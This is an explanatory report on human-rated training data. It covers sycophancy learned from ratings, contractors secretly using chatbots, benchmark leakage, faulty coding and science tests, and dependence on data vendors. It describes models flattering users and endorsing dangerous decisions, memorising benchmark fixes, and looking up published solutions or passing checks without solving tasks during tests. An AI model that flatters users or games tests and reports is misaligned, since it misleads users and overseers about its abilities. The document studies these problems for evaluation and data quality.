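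The outcome is different if the prompt reveals what the user believes. A reward model can learn to score B higher when the user mentions praying and A higher otherwise, if the training data contains enough prompts of both kinds.

### How ratings teach flattery

A model that learns to match its answers to users' beliefs can also learn to agree with their mistakes. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate.

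Ratings can make a model sycophantic even if raters aren't especially vain. Suppose a user states something false, and answer A agrees while answer B corrects the mistake. If 10% of raters check the fact and choose B, and the other 90% go by impression and choose A 60% of the time, A wins 54% of comparisons and scores 0.16 higher. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model would agree with the user about 83% of the time. If more than one rater in six checked the fact, B would win most comparisons. Time limits that discourage checking could therefore make a model more sycophantic even if raters' tastes stayed the same.

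Evidence from real models supports this explanation. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human feedback made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, especially larger models. A year later, Sharma and colleagues examined Anthropic's preference data and found that both the raters and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one.

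In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. Users had complained that it praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. By this account, the trouble came from users' ratings rather than from contractors following guidelines, which is a good argument for giving raters rules about flattery.

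People's immediate approval of an answer is also a poor guide to what they value later. In a randomised 2024 study, Carro found that sycophancy reduced people's trust in an assistant. A lab that records only which answer people pick would miss that loss of trust.

### Possible remedies

A representative sample of raters corrects a skewed pool. If 70% of users prefer secular comfort but only 40% of a lab's raters do, the model will learn a preference that most users don't share. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting small groups of participants choose one model for everyone. Larger groups generally chose better than smaller ones, and 100 American men made a worse choice for the American public than 100 representative people. However, 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better on average for the whole population than the representative group did, while leaving non-white participants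 worse off.

People in a representative sample still disagree. The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four. In the bereavement example, the 70% would still outvote the 30%, because a perfectly representative pool would have the same split.

Raters also can't choose an answer they aren't shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Models trained on the ordinary sets barely moved towards a chosen value, whereas those trained on the diverse sets beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o made the choices, so the experiment shows what models can learn from varied answers, not what people would choose. The change is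 still easy to make, and recruiting more varied raters would achieve much less without it.

Separate reward models would let the 70% and the 30% each have their own answer, but the lab would have to work out which group each user belongs to. If it guessed correctly 80% of the time, 80% of users would get the answer they prefer, compared with 70% under the single model. But dividing 100,000 comparisons equally among 22 groups would leave about 4,500 for each, and people within a group also disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which tests ways of predicting individual ratings, describes an earlier system that did better than one using the text alone but gained nothing from raters' demographics. A person's past choices may be a better guide than their age or nationality. Researchers at MIT reported in 2026 that personalisation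 can also make models more sycophantic.

Writing principles down works best where raters' tastes are the problem, as with flattery, which OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage in their published documents on how their models should behave. Publishing rules also lets outsiders object to them, which they could not do with Meta's until someone leaked them. But people agree on some principles much more than others. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with a wide spread. Participants' stated preferences also matched their ratings of actual conversations only weakly, so a vote on principles could produce a different model from a vote on answers.

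A lab might write a rule telling the model to follow any beliefs the bereaved user mentions and otherwise stay neutral. This would serve religious users who mention their faith much better than the single reward model does. Those who don't mention it would get a neutral answer because the lab chose that for them.

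## Machine-written work sold as human

Undisclosed machine-written data is work sold as human judgement when an AI model wrote the text or made the choice. For example, if a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on the one it picks, the data records the chatbot's preference. The vendor may not know about this either, since contractors can hide their use of a chatbot from the vendor as easily as from the lab.

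Labs also deliberately buy or make machine-written data, called synthetic data. They then know which model produced it, pay what machine output costs, and can check for that model's usual faults. Labs may also agree to have AI do part of a job, as with much of Snorkel's checking.

### Hard cases

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a rubric on a lease dispute and gets twelve criteria. She deletes two, rewrites four, leaves six unchanged, and adds one about a notice period that the chatbot missed. If the lab ordered a rubric written by a lawyer without AI, the six unchanged criteria are undisclosed machine-written data, even though she read and approved each one. If the lab had agreed to the chatbot, the same file would be human work with permitted help, and the lab would know to look for gaps in the chatbot's draft.

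The case is clearer when a rater asks a model which answer is better. A comparison records only that choice, so if the model makes it, the comparison contains no human judgment. The rater would still be supplying human judgment if they used the model only to look up a drug's maximum dose and then judged the answers alone.

Whether it matters that a contractor used software for help with language depends on what the lab is paying for. If a Brazilian doctor uses software to correct the English in her rubric, the medical judgement is still hers. But when she writes a demonstration, the model learns from her wording, so the software changes the product. Some projects avoid this distinction by banning all such software. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that people who review other contractors' work for OpenAI may not use even Grammarly or translation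 software.

### How often paid workers use AI

Early estimates of how many crowd workers used language models to produce text were high. One from 2023, cited in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), was 30% to 40%. The best recent measurement is much lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who take part in paid research on Prolific and use ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the message times to 712,930 submissions these people had made since December 2022. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what each study asked for.

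AI had written the work in 1.00% of submissions. About 68% of the workers had used it to do so at least once, but 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the cases. The 1% includes submissions to studies that allowed AI, because the researchers usually could not see a study's rules.

The lead author checked the classifier on 100 submissions during which the worker had messaged ChatGPT. The classifier's labels matched the author's on 88 of them, a kappa of 0.76. Classifier errors cannot change the result much, since workers had messaged ChatGPT during only 1.76% of all submissions. A bigger limitation is that 76.5% of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect.

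Asking workers directly seems to miss much of their AI use. In a separate sample of Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. An indirect method, in which people reported only how many statements on a list were true, gave 14%. About 63% of that sample used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the sample should have said yes. Some workers may have forgotten a single use among hundreds of studies, and the 408 may have been more active than most.

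Rates also vary greatly between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting while people answered a survey about drones in summer 2025. It flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have run many of the accounts. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, so the method's error rates are unknown.

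Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for the experts whom vendors recruit. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, which suggests that the rate among experts could be higher than 1%. But vendors forbid AI more consistently, and chatbots are little help when the task is to find something they get wrong.

The evidence about vendors is anecdotal. Two of three contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one who had used it shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts establish that some contractors use AI, but not how many, since only those who are caught are fired. Buyers' impressions are weaker evidence. An engineer at the robotics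 company Dexterity told The Information that Scale's labels seemed almost AI-generated, but people can produce poor labels too.

### Why checks miss some of it

Detectors are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. They do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and after someone has paraphrased the output, and text that a person and a model wrote together is harder still, as Velutharambath and colleagues explain. Even an accurate detector can be misleading when machine-written work is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of such work and wrongly flags 2% of human work. In a batch of 10,000 tasks, the results would be:

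| Machine-written share | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |

At a rate of 1%, a vendor that fired people over a single flag would mostly be firing honest workers. It would do better to look at many tasks by the same person. If it acted only after four flags in 20 tasks, it would wrongly accuse fewer than one honest worker in 1,000 and catch almost everyone who used AI for half their tasks. This assumes that false flags are random, but they may not be, because someone with a formal style could trigger the detector repeatedly.

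The instructions for OpenAI's contractors ban AI detectors as unreliable and tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) supports this approach, finding signs of AI use across a person's full set of answers as well as in single ones. Reviewers are not allowed to tell workers what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide, but this also makes it harder for an honest worker to answer the accusation.

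Human reviewers can be good at detecting machine-written text, but they need the right experience. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that such people detect it accurately. However, only five of ten recruits passed a five-question trial, although all ten had edited AI text and worked as writers or editors. The two readers in Xu and Malkin's study accepted 11 participants whom the logs had flagged.

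Keystroke logs can detect pasting, but not a rater who reads a chatbot's verdict on a phone and then clicks the same choice. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% still seemed to use AI. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7%, who may have disabled the script, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. OpenAI's reviewers watch for very fast work, but speed is also a doubtful sign of AI use. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, though that difference could be due to chance.

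A ban on AI does little if nobody enforces it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly forbade AI. The researchers had paid for all of them. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions, but more than half of all AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Preference comparisons have the same weakness, because a click has no writing style to examine.

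### Shared errors

Majority voting stops correcting mistakes when most of the raters on a task copy the same chatbot. If two of three raters copy its choice, they outvote the third, and the majority is exactly as accurate as the chatbot. If 1% of raters copy the chatbot and are spread randomly across tasks, two or more of them will end up on the same task about three times in 10,000, but if 30% do, this happens on 22% of tasks.

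The average accuracy may not fall much. If raters and the chatbot were each right 80% of the time and 30% of raters copied the chatbot, the accuracy of a three-person majority would fall from 89.6% to 87.5%. The greater harm is that the added errors follow a pattern, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove them.

Using different chatbots helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors. Better chatbots would therefore make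 fewer mistakes, but a vote would correct fewer of those that remain.

Asking the chatbot again may not reveal the mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed six of the same 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both usually repeated it very consistently.

Shared errors also make the data look better. Two raters who always copy the same chatbot have a kappa of 1, and Dawid and Skene's method could score them as more accurate than a third rater who worked alone. If three doctors start their rubrics from one chatbot's draft, and the draft omits the danger signs of a head injury, all three rubrics may omit them. A reviewer who asks the same chatbot for missing criteria may find nothing wrong.

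### The helper's tastes

A chatbot's preferences enter the data along with its errors. Xu and Malkin asked survey participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, participants called for deletion in 29.6% of the apparently human answers, compared with 11.1% of the suspected machine answers. A lab that trained on the suspected answers would mistake a chatbot's habits for public opinion.

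If another model later grades the trained one, training on the chatbot's output can also raise the trained model's score. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after a judge model's bias towards models trained on a related model's output. The judge may be the same model that produced the training data, a model derived from it, or another member of its family. The bias can occur even if no test questions leak.

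To measure the bias, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the original models judge the copies against one another. For each copy, they calculated

excess = (W - M)/M

W is the copy's win rate when judged by the model that supplied its training data, and M is the average of W and the same copy's win rate when judged by the other copy's supplier. If those two win rates are 60% and 40%, M is 50% and the excess is 10 points out of 50, or 20%. The preference leakage score is the average excess for the two copies.

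On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 28.7% with one small model and 37.1% with another. If the excess was the same for both copies, a score of 37.1% would mean that each copy won about 69% of the time when its own supplier was the judge and 31% when the other supplier was. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, possibly because those two judges rate answers similarly. The models are from 2024, and the score shows that each judge tends to favour its own copy but not which judge is right.

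The bias grew with the share of machine-written data in the training set. A few contractors secretly using a chatbot would therefore probably cause much less bias than training entirely on its answers. But a lab that doesn't know about the chatbot can't avoid the bias by choosing a judge unrelated to it. The bias matters for rubrics too, because language models usually do the grading.

### Using a rival's model

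A contractor's choice of chatbot can also create a legal problem. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms contain a similar ban. These bans are meant to stop rivals from cheaply copying a model's abilities by training on its answers.

Suppose a contractor on a Google project has ChatGPT write a rubric and submits it as her own. Google may then train Gemini on OpenAI's output without knowing it. The contractor accepted OpenAI's terms when she opened her account, so she is the most obvious person to have broken them. If she works for Mercor, she has also broken its ban on language models. She may also have given a confidential task to a competitor by pasting it into ChatGPT. Google's position would probably depend on what it knew and on the terms of its own agreements.

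A lab that wants to allow AI help can avoid these problems by giving contractors its own model. But the new model trained on their work then learns the old one's preferences, and a grader from the same model family may reward it for them.

### Whether machine help improves the work

Machine help can improve data. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which language models matched or beat crowd workers, but most of those studies involved assigning labels rather than complex judgement. Stronger evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where a model guided by people did better than either people or a model alone.

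Those results support AI help that the buyer has planned and can check. Workers who use AI secretly may also be careless. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of the suspected AI users passed a simple reading question, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots answered the question correctly, so the suspected users had probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them. Most of them were on Mechanical Turk, so the gap is weaker evidence about professionals.

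The order of work probably matters too. Wu found that people often defended a choice they had not made, so an expert who starts from a chatbot's draft may accept too much of it. A lab could instead have the expert answer first, then show the model's suggestion and allow changes. If it kept both versions, it could check how often experts changed their answers and whether the changes improved them.

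## Leaked and faulty test items

Test leakage occurs when a model's training data contains test items, their answers or close copies. Even a prompt and rubric that a doctor wrote carefully and without AI are a poor test for a model that has trained on them. Leakage spoils an item only for models that trained on it, while a faulty item, such as one with a wrong answer key, can misgrade any model.

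Leakage harms tests more than other data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that data can be reused, but that leakage lowers its future value. A lab's training tasks still teach its model something if a rival trains on them too, but a test stops working for any lab that trains on it.

### Degrees of leakage

The clearest case of leakage is an exact copy of a test item in the training data. If the prompt about the 71-year-old man on a blood thinner appears there with its rubric, the model can learn which points earn credit. Its score on that item is then weak evidence of how it would advise another patient. Models do not retain everything in their training data, so the effect on the score depends on how much of the item the model memorized.

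A paraphrased test item has different details but almost the same criteria. The patient might be a 68-year-old woman on the same drug who hit her head on a cupboard door. A model trained on her case learns some medicine, but it also learns the answer to the test item, so its score is partly false. A search for copied sentences would not find the leak.

Sometimes only the answer to a test item leaks. Many programming tests use bugs that volunteers fixed years ago, so the fix is public even if the wording of the test item isn't. If the test is supposed to show that a model can work out the fix, the score is invalid when the model has already seen it.

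The hard case is new training tasks written to resemble the test. Suppose a lab's model does badly on a public medical test, and the lab orders 2,000 new prompts with the same subjects, format and kind of rubric. This is normally lawful and involves no leaked test items. The model's higher score afterward accurately reflects its performance on items of that kind, but it may be a weaker measure of its medical ability in general. If the score rises from 60% to 75% on this test but only from 60% to 62% on a medical test by other authors, most of the gain is specific to the first test. If both scores rise by 15 points, the lab has probably built a better medical model.

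Ordinary research has the same limitation. Gunjal and colleagues trained their model on some HealthBench conversations and tested it on others. Its score is a fair result on HealthBench, but a model that hadn't trained on those conversations might give equally good advice and score lower. No sharp line separates a lookalike from a paraphrase. One practical rule is to call a training task a paraphrase if graders could use its rubric on the test item with little change.

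### What a leak adds to a score

Suppose a test has 500 items and a model can truly solve 60% of items like these. If 50 items leak and the model gets them all right, it also solves 270 of the other 450 and scores 320 out of 500, or 64%. In general:

inflation = leaked share × (score on leaked items - true ability)

If 10% of a test's items leaked, and a model solved all of them instead of the 60% it would have solved without the leak, its score would be inflated by 0.10 × (1.00 - 0.60) = 0.04, or four points. If the model remembered only enough to solve 80% of the leaked items, the inflation would be two points.

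Inflation of four points is hard to notice on a 500-item test. For a model with a true ability of 60%, the sampling error, which is how much a score typically varies with the random choice of items, is √(0.60 × 0.40/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The model would score 64% or more about 4% of the time without any leak. Lengthening the test to 5,000 items reduces the sampling error to 0.7 points, but if a tenth of the items leak, the inflation is still four points.

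The same leak adds only one point to the score of a model with a true ability of 90%, so leaks raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. But near the top of a ranking, one point can change the order.

A lab that knows which items leaked can easily detect the effect. In the example, the model scores 100% on the 50 leaked items and 60% on the rest. The sampling error on 50 items is about seven points, so the 40-point gap could not plausibly be due to luck.

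### How a vendor could carry items across

A lab can search its own training data for copies of its tests, but it cannot see what a vendor's contractors wrote for someone else. A cardiologist might write test items for one lab in March and training tasks for another in September. She would naturally draw on the same cases, and she may not know which work is for a test. If 100 doctors each write five items for a 500-item test, and 40 of them later reuse one of their own items in training tasks, 8% of the test leaks. A model that would otherwise score 60% could then gain up to 3.2 points.

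A vendor whose contract allows resale might also sell the same tasks to one lab for training and to another for testing. If the second lab then used those tasks to compare its own model with the first lab's, the first lab's model would get an inflated score.

Scale, Surge and Mercor all sell both training tasks and tests. A firm that sells both knows what earns a high score on its test, so it can write training tasks that closely resemble the test items without copying them. It also has a motive to do so, since a customer whose score rises after buying its data is good advertising.

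These overlaps are well documented, but they only make leakage possible. The best evidence of actual leakage concerns public code that labs collected without vendors. Test items could also spread if contractors paste them into a chatbot or thieves steal a vendor's files.

### What models remember from a public test

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before someone fixed it. It writes its own fix, which must pass automatic tests it cannot see.

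OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for leaks. GPT-5 received each task with its answer and had 15 turns to find out what another model had memorized. It prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much each revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

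All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count of these tasks, so it is unknown how much the scores were inflated.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, or 6.2% of the test, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that this setting had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework the task came from. If all 31 successes depended on memorized details like this, memorization added 6.2 points to the model's score, and it may also have helped on ordinary tasks. But some of this is legitimate knowledge, because an experienced Django programmer might also remember the setting.

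### Private sets, marker strings and twin tests

The simplest protection against leaks is to keep the test private. In September 2025, Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and kept only part of it private. The 731 public tasks, out of 1,865, come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Scale hoped this would deter labs from training on the code.

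Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), promised code that models had not yet seen. That was too strong for the public set, because anyone can download its code, whatever the licence. OpenAI searched for leaks and found some in SWE-bench Pro, but they were much rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Even a fully private test has weak points. The people who wrote it remember their items. A lab whose model runs on its own servers receives the prompts during the test and could keep them. Outsiders can't check the items for faults. OpenAI still recommends privately written tests, citing its own GDPval as an example, but concedes that they take a lot of resources.

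A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that test developers put in every file of a test so that labs can delete any document containing it before training. If a trained model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on at least one of those files. The string doesn't keep a test out of the training data if the lab doesn't filter for it, and it is lost when someone retypes an item, paraphrases it or posts just the answer. A contractor who rewrites a test case from memory, for example, would leave it out without meaning to.

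A twin test consists of new items that match those of an existing test in subject and difficulty. A model should do equally well on both tests if it has learned the skill, but worse on the twin if it has memorised the original items. In 2024, researchers at Scale wrote a twin of GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Some models scored clearly lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

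Twins need to be large. In the earlier example, the model would score 64% on the original and 60% on a 500-item twin. The sampling error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Each test would need about 1,200 items before a four-point gap was twice the sampling error. The twin must also be as hard as the original, because a twin that is four points harder produces the same gap as a leak. Its makers can check the difficulty by giving both tests to people, or to models that finished training before the original appeared. A twin does not detect lookalike training, since a model that has practised that type of item will do well on both tests. A test of the same skill in a different format is better for that. A twin can also leak once it is published.

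### Faults in coding tests

In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers screen each of 1,699 tasks for faults and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it audited the 138 of those 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported.

They judged 59.4% of these tasks faulty, meaning that the description or the checks made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% the checks were too strict. One check required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8% the checks covered features that the description left out. A further 5.1% had other faults.

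The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks, so it represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole test. o3 consistently solved the other 362, so their checks must accept at least one solution, but they may also accept wrong ones.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that test as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

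Tasks counted as "broken" if their checks were too strict or let incomplete work pass, or if their descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions specified one space but whose checks required two.

The estimate could be too low, because no person reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be slightly too high, because the filter's analysis may have influenced the engineers. They had to form their own view first, but they could then read the analysis before assigning a label.

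OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because its models are graded on SWE-bench Pro and a lab benefits when people blame a test for its models' failures. The test also belongs to Scale, which OpenAI had stopped using and which Meta partly owns. But OpenAI was criticising its own earlier advice, and Scale's repair of the test supports much of the criticism.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes that repair, which took 23 contracted engineers 404 hours. Language models screened all 731 tasks for faults by comparing instructions, checks and failed attempts, and the engineers ruled on every fault suspected in the final round. When an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone. The project repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

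| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the checks | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Checks miss part of the task | 1 | 33 |
| Grading program or computer setup is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total is 480 tasks, or 66% of the public set, but it is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because Scale counted every task whose own files it changed, even if the change was small. Most of the 228 repairs to grading and setup only narrowed which checks the program ran or corrected how it read the results. Without the grading and "other" rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29%. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two groups may not contain the same tasks.

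Scale wants people to keep using its test, so it has a reason to find faults it can repair and then declare the repaired test sound. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the repaired version for the opposite fault, checks that accept wrong work. He asked a language model for fixes that would pass without solving the problem. In 23 of 100 sampled tasks, at least one such fix passed although it behaved differently from the reference solution. This shows that the checks can accept wrong work, but a model trying to solve the task might never write such a fix. The paper is also a preprint by a single author.

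The same fault in a training task rewards the model for wrong work. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed the checks, taken from a public set used to train a coding model. AI reviewers judged 60 of them, or 6.9%, to be wrong fixes, but no person confirmed those verdicts.

### Faults in mathematics and science tests

Newly written tasks can be faulty too. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its expert-written test of very difficult mathematics, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch was auditing its own test, which OpenAI had paid for. It had an interest in keeping the test credible, but admitting so many errors was embarrassing. An error in a problem doesn't necessarily make its final answer wrong, so the old version didn't necessarily reject correct solutions to 42% of the problems.

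Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert questions that Scale built with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI agents for science, reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse screened the questions with its own literature-search agent, then had human experts judge a sample. The finding was also publicity for the agent. The exam's organisers later had experts review questions in the same subjects and estimated that about 18% were problematic. Neither figure applies to the whole exam, much of which is mathematics.

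The organisers' selection method probably made wrong answer keys more common. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is always marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and models fail 10% of the other 950. The filter keeps those 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. A lab that orders tasks its current model can't solve creates the same problem, unless someone checks the answers afterwards.

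### How models reached 80.3%

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%.

One reason is that a broken task can be too easy. For 9.4% of all tasks in OpenAI's audit, the engineers most often chose weak checks as the main fault. Subtracting these from the 34.1% they judged broken leaves 24.7% that might reject correct work. If all of those were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, five points below what models achieved.

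Models must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair checks. A model that solved 95% of the tasks with fair checks would score 71.5% from those alone, and would need to pass about 36% of the tasks with unfair checks to reach 80.3%. It could pass those by guessing the expected name from similar code or by remembering the original fix.

A model could also look up the answer during the test. This differs from test leakage because the answer need not be in the training data, but it also inflates the score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when it could no longer look up published fixes. Jain works for Cursor, which has its own coding model and test to promote, but Scale's researchers also found the problem. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026)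 looked for cheating on tasks that all the compared models from one developer had passed. They found it on 24% of such tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% with Claude Fable 5. In later comparisons, they found it on 11% with Fable 5.1 and none with GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise may also come from better software around the model, such as the program that lets it read files and run commands. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives three scores for GPT-5.4: 50.5% in a plain setup, 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding program, and 57.7% as reported by OpenAI. The 7.2-point difference between the lowest and highest scores is larger than the inflation from the 50 leaked items in the earlier example.

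Much of the improvement was probably real. Dan and colleagues retested models on the 642 remaining tasks after blocking internet access and removing the fixes from the code's history. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and at least one of the leading models solved every task. The original instructions for one repaired task didn't say to drop ".app" from an application's name, although the checks required it. No model solved that version, but all five models in the comparison solved the task once the instructions included this requirement.

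Faults in the test had therefore lowered scores while look-ups raised them, and the two effects partly cancelled out in the 80.3% score. The near-perfect scores on the repaired test may still be partly due to memorization, because the original fixes were public before these models finished training.

The choice of test can change which model appears best. In mid-June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a test from Datacurve, which also sells coding data to labs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding program with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points after the change and overtook Anthropic's with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Rajan found tasks that accepted wrong fixes in DeepSWE too, though only 9 of 112.

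## What dependence on a few vendors means

Artificial Analysis could simply replace one coding test in its index with another, but a lab that wants to replace a data vendor has to find another supplier, try it out and write new instructions. The lab's rivals may already use that supplier. Dependence on vendors can mean four different things.

The market can be concentrated among sellers, when a few vendors make most of the sales, or among buyers, when a few labs make most of the purchases. The switching cost is the money and time a lab needs to move its work from one vendor to another. Rival labs have a common exposure when they share a vendor, because one leak or failure there can harm all of them at once.

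Seller concentration, difficulty switching and common exposure can each occur without the others. A market with only two vendors would be highly concentrated even if a lab could move between them in a week. Switching would be hard in a market with fifty vendors if each move took a year. Labs would also have a common exposure if they all chose the same vendor, even with fifty available.

### Concentration on both sides

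Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares. If five vendors had 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the market, the index would be

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 2,650

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of vendors' percentage market shares, would be 10,000 for a single vendor with the whole market and 2,000 for five equal vendors. Squaring gives large vendors more weight, so merging the two largest vendors in the example would raise the index by 2,000, while merging the two smallest would raise it by 200. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

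The index for human data is unknown because nobody has reliable figures for market shares. The seven vendors' latest revenue figures add up to about $7.8 billion. If those vendors were the whole market, the index would be about 2,360. If the market were worth $15 billion, the top of Ansari's estimate, and many tiny suppliers shared the rest, the index would be about 630. Even a correct index for the whole market could mislead a lab that needs haemophilia specialists, because perhaps only two vendors can supply them.

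Buyers are concentrated too. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models. The Information reports that Mercor told potential investors its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. How much each one buys is not public. If one of them accounted for a quarter of Mercor's sales, losing that lab would hurt Mercor badly, while the lab would lose only one of several suppliers.

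Commentators disagree about which side depends more on the other. The headline of 周's *揭秘Mercor* (2026) calls Mercor an outsourcing company that can take OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat. The Information argues that data vendors are important but not absolutely crucial, because customers have sometimes cut their spending. Vendors have looked for other customers to make up for such cuts, and Scale once missed its revenue and profit targets for a year.

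When a lab cancels work, vendors can pass much of the loss on to contractors. For every $100 of work cancelled, Mercor loses the $33 it would have kept and its contractors lose the other $67.

### Meta's stake in Scale

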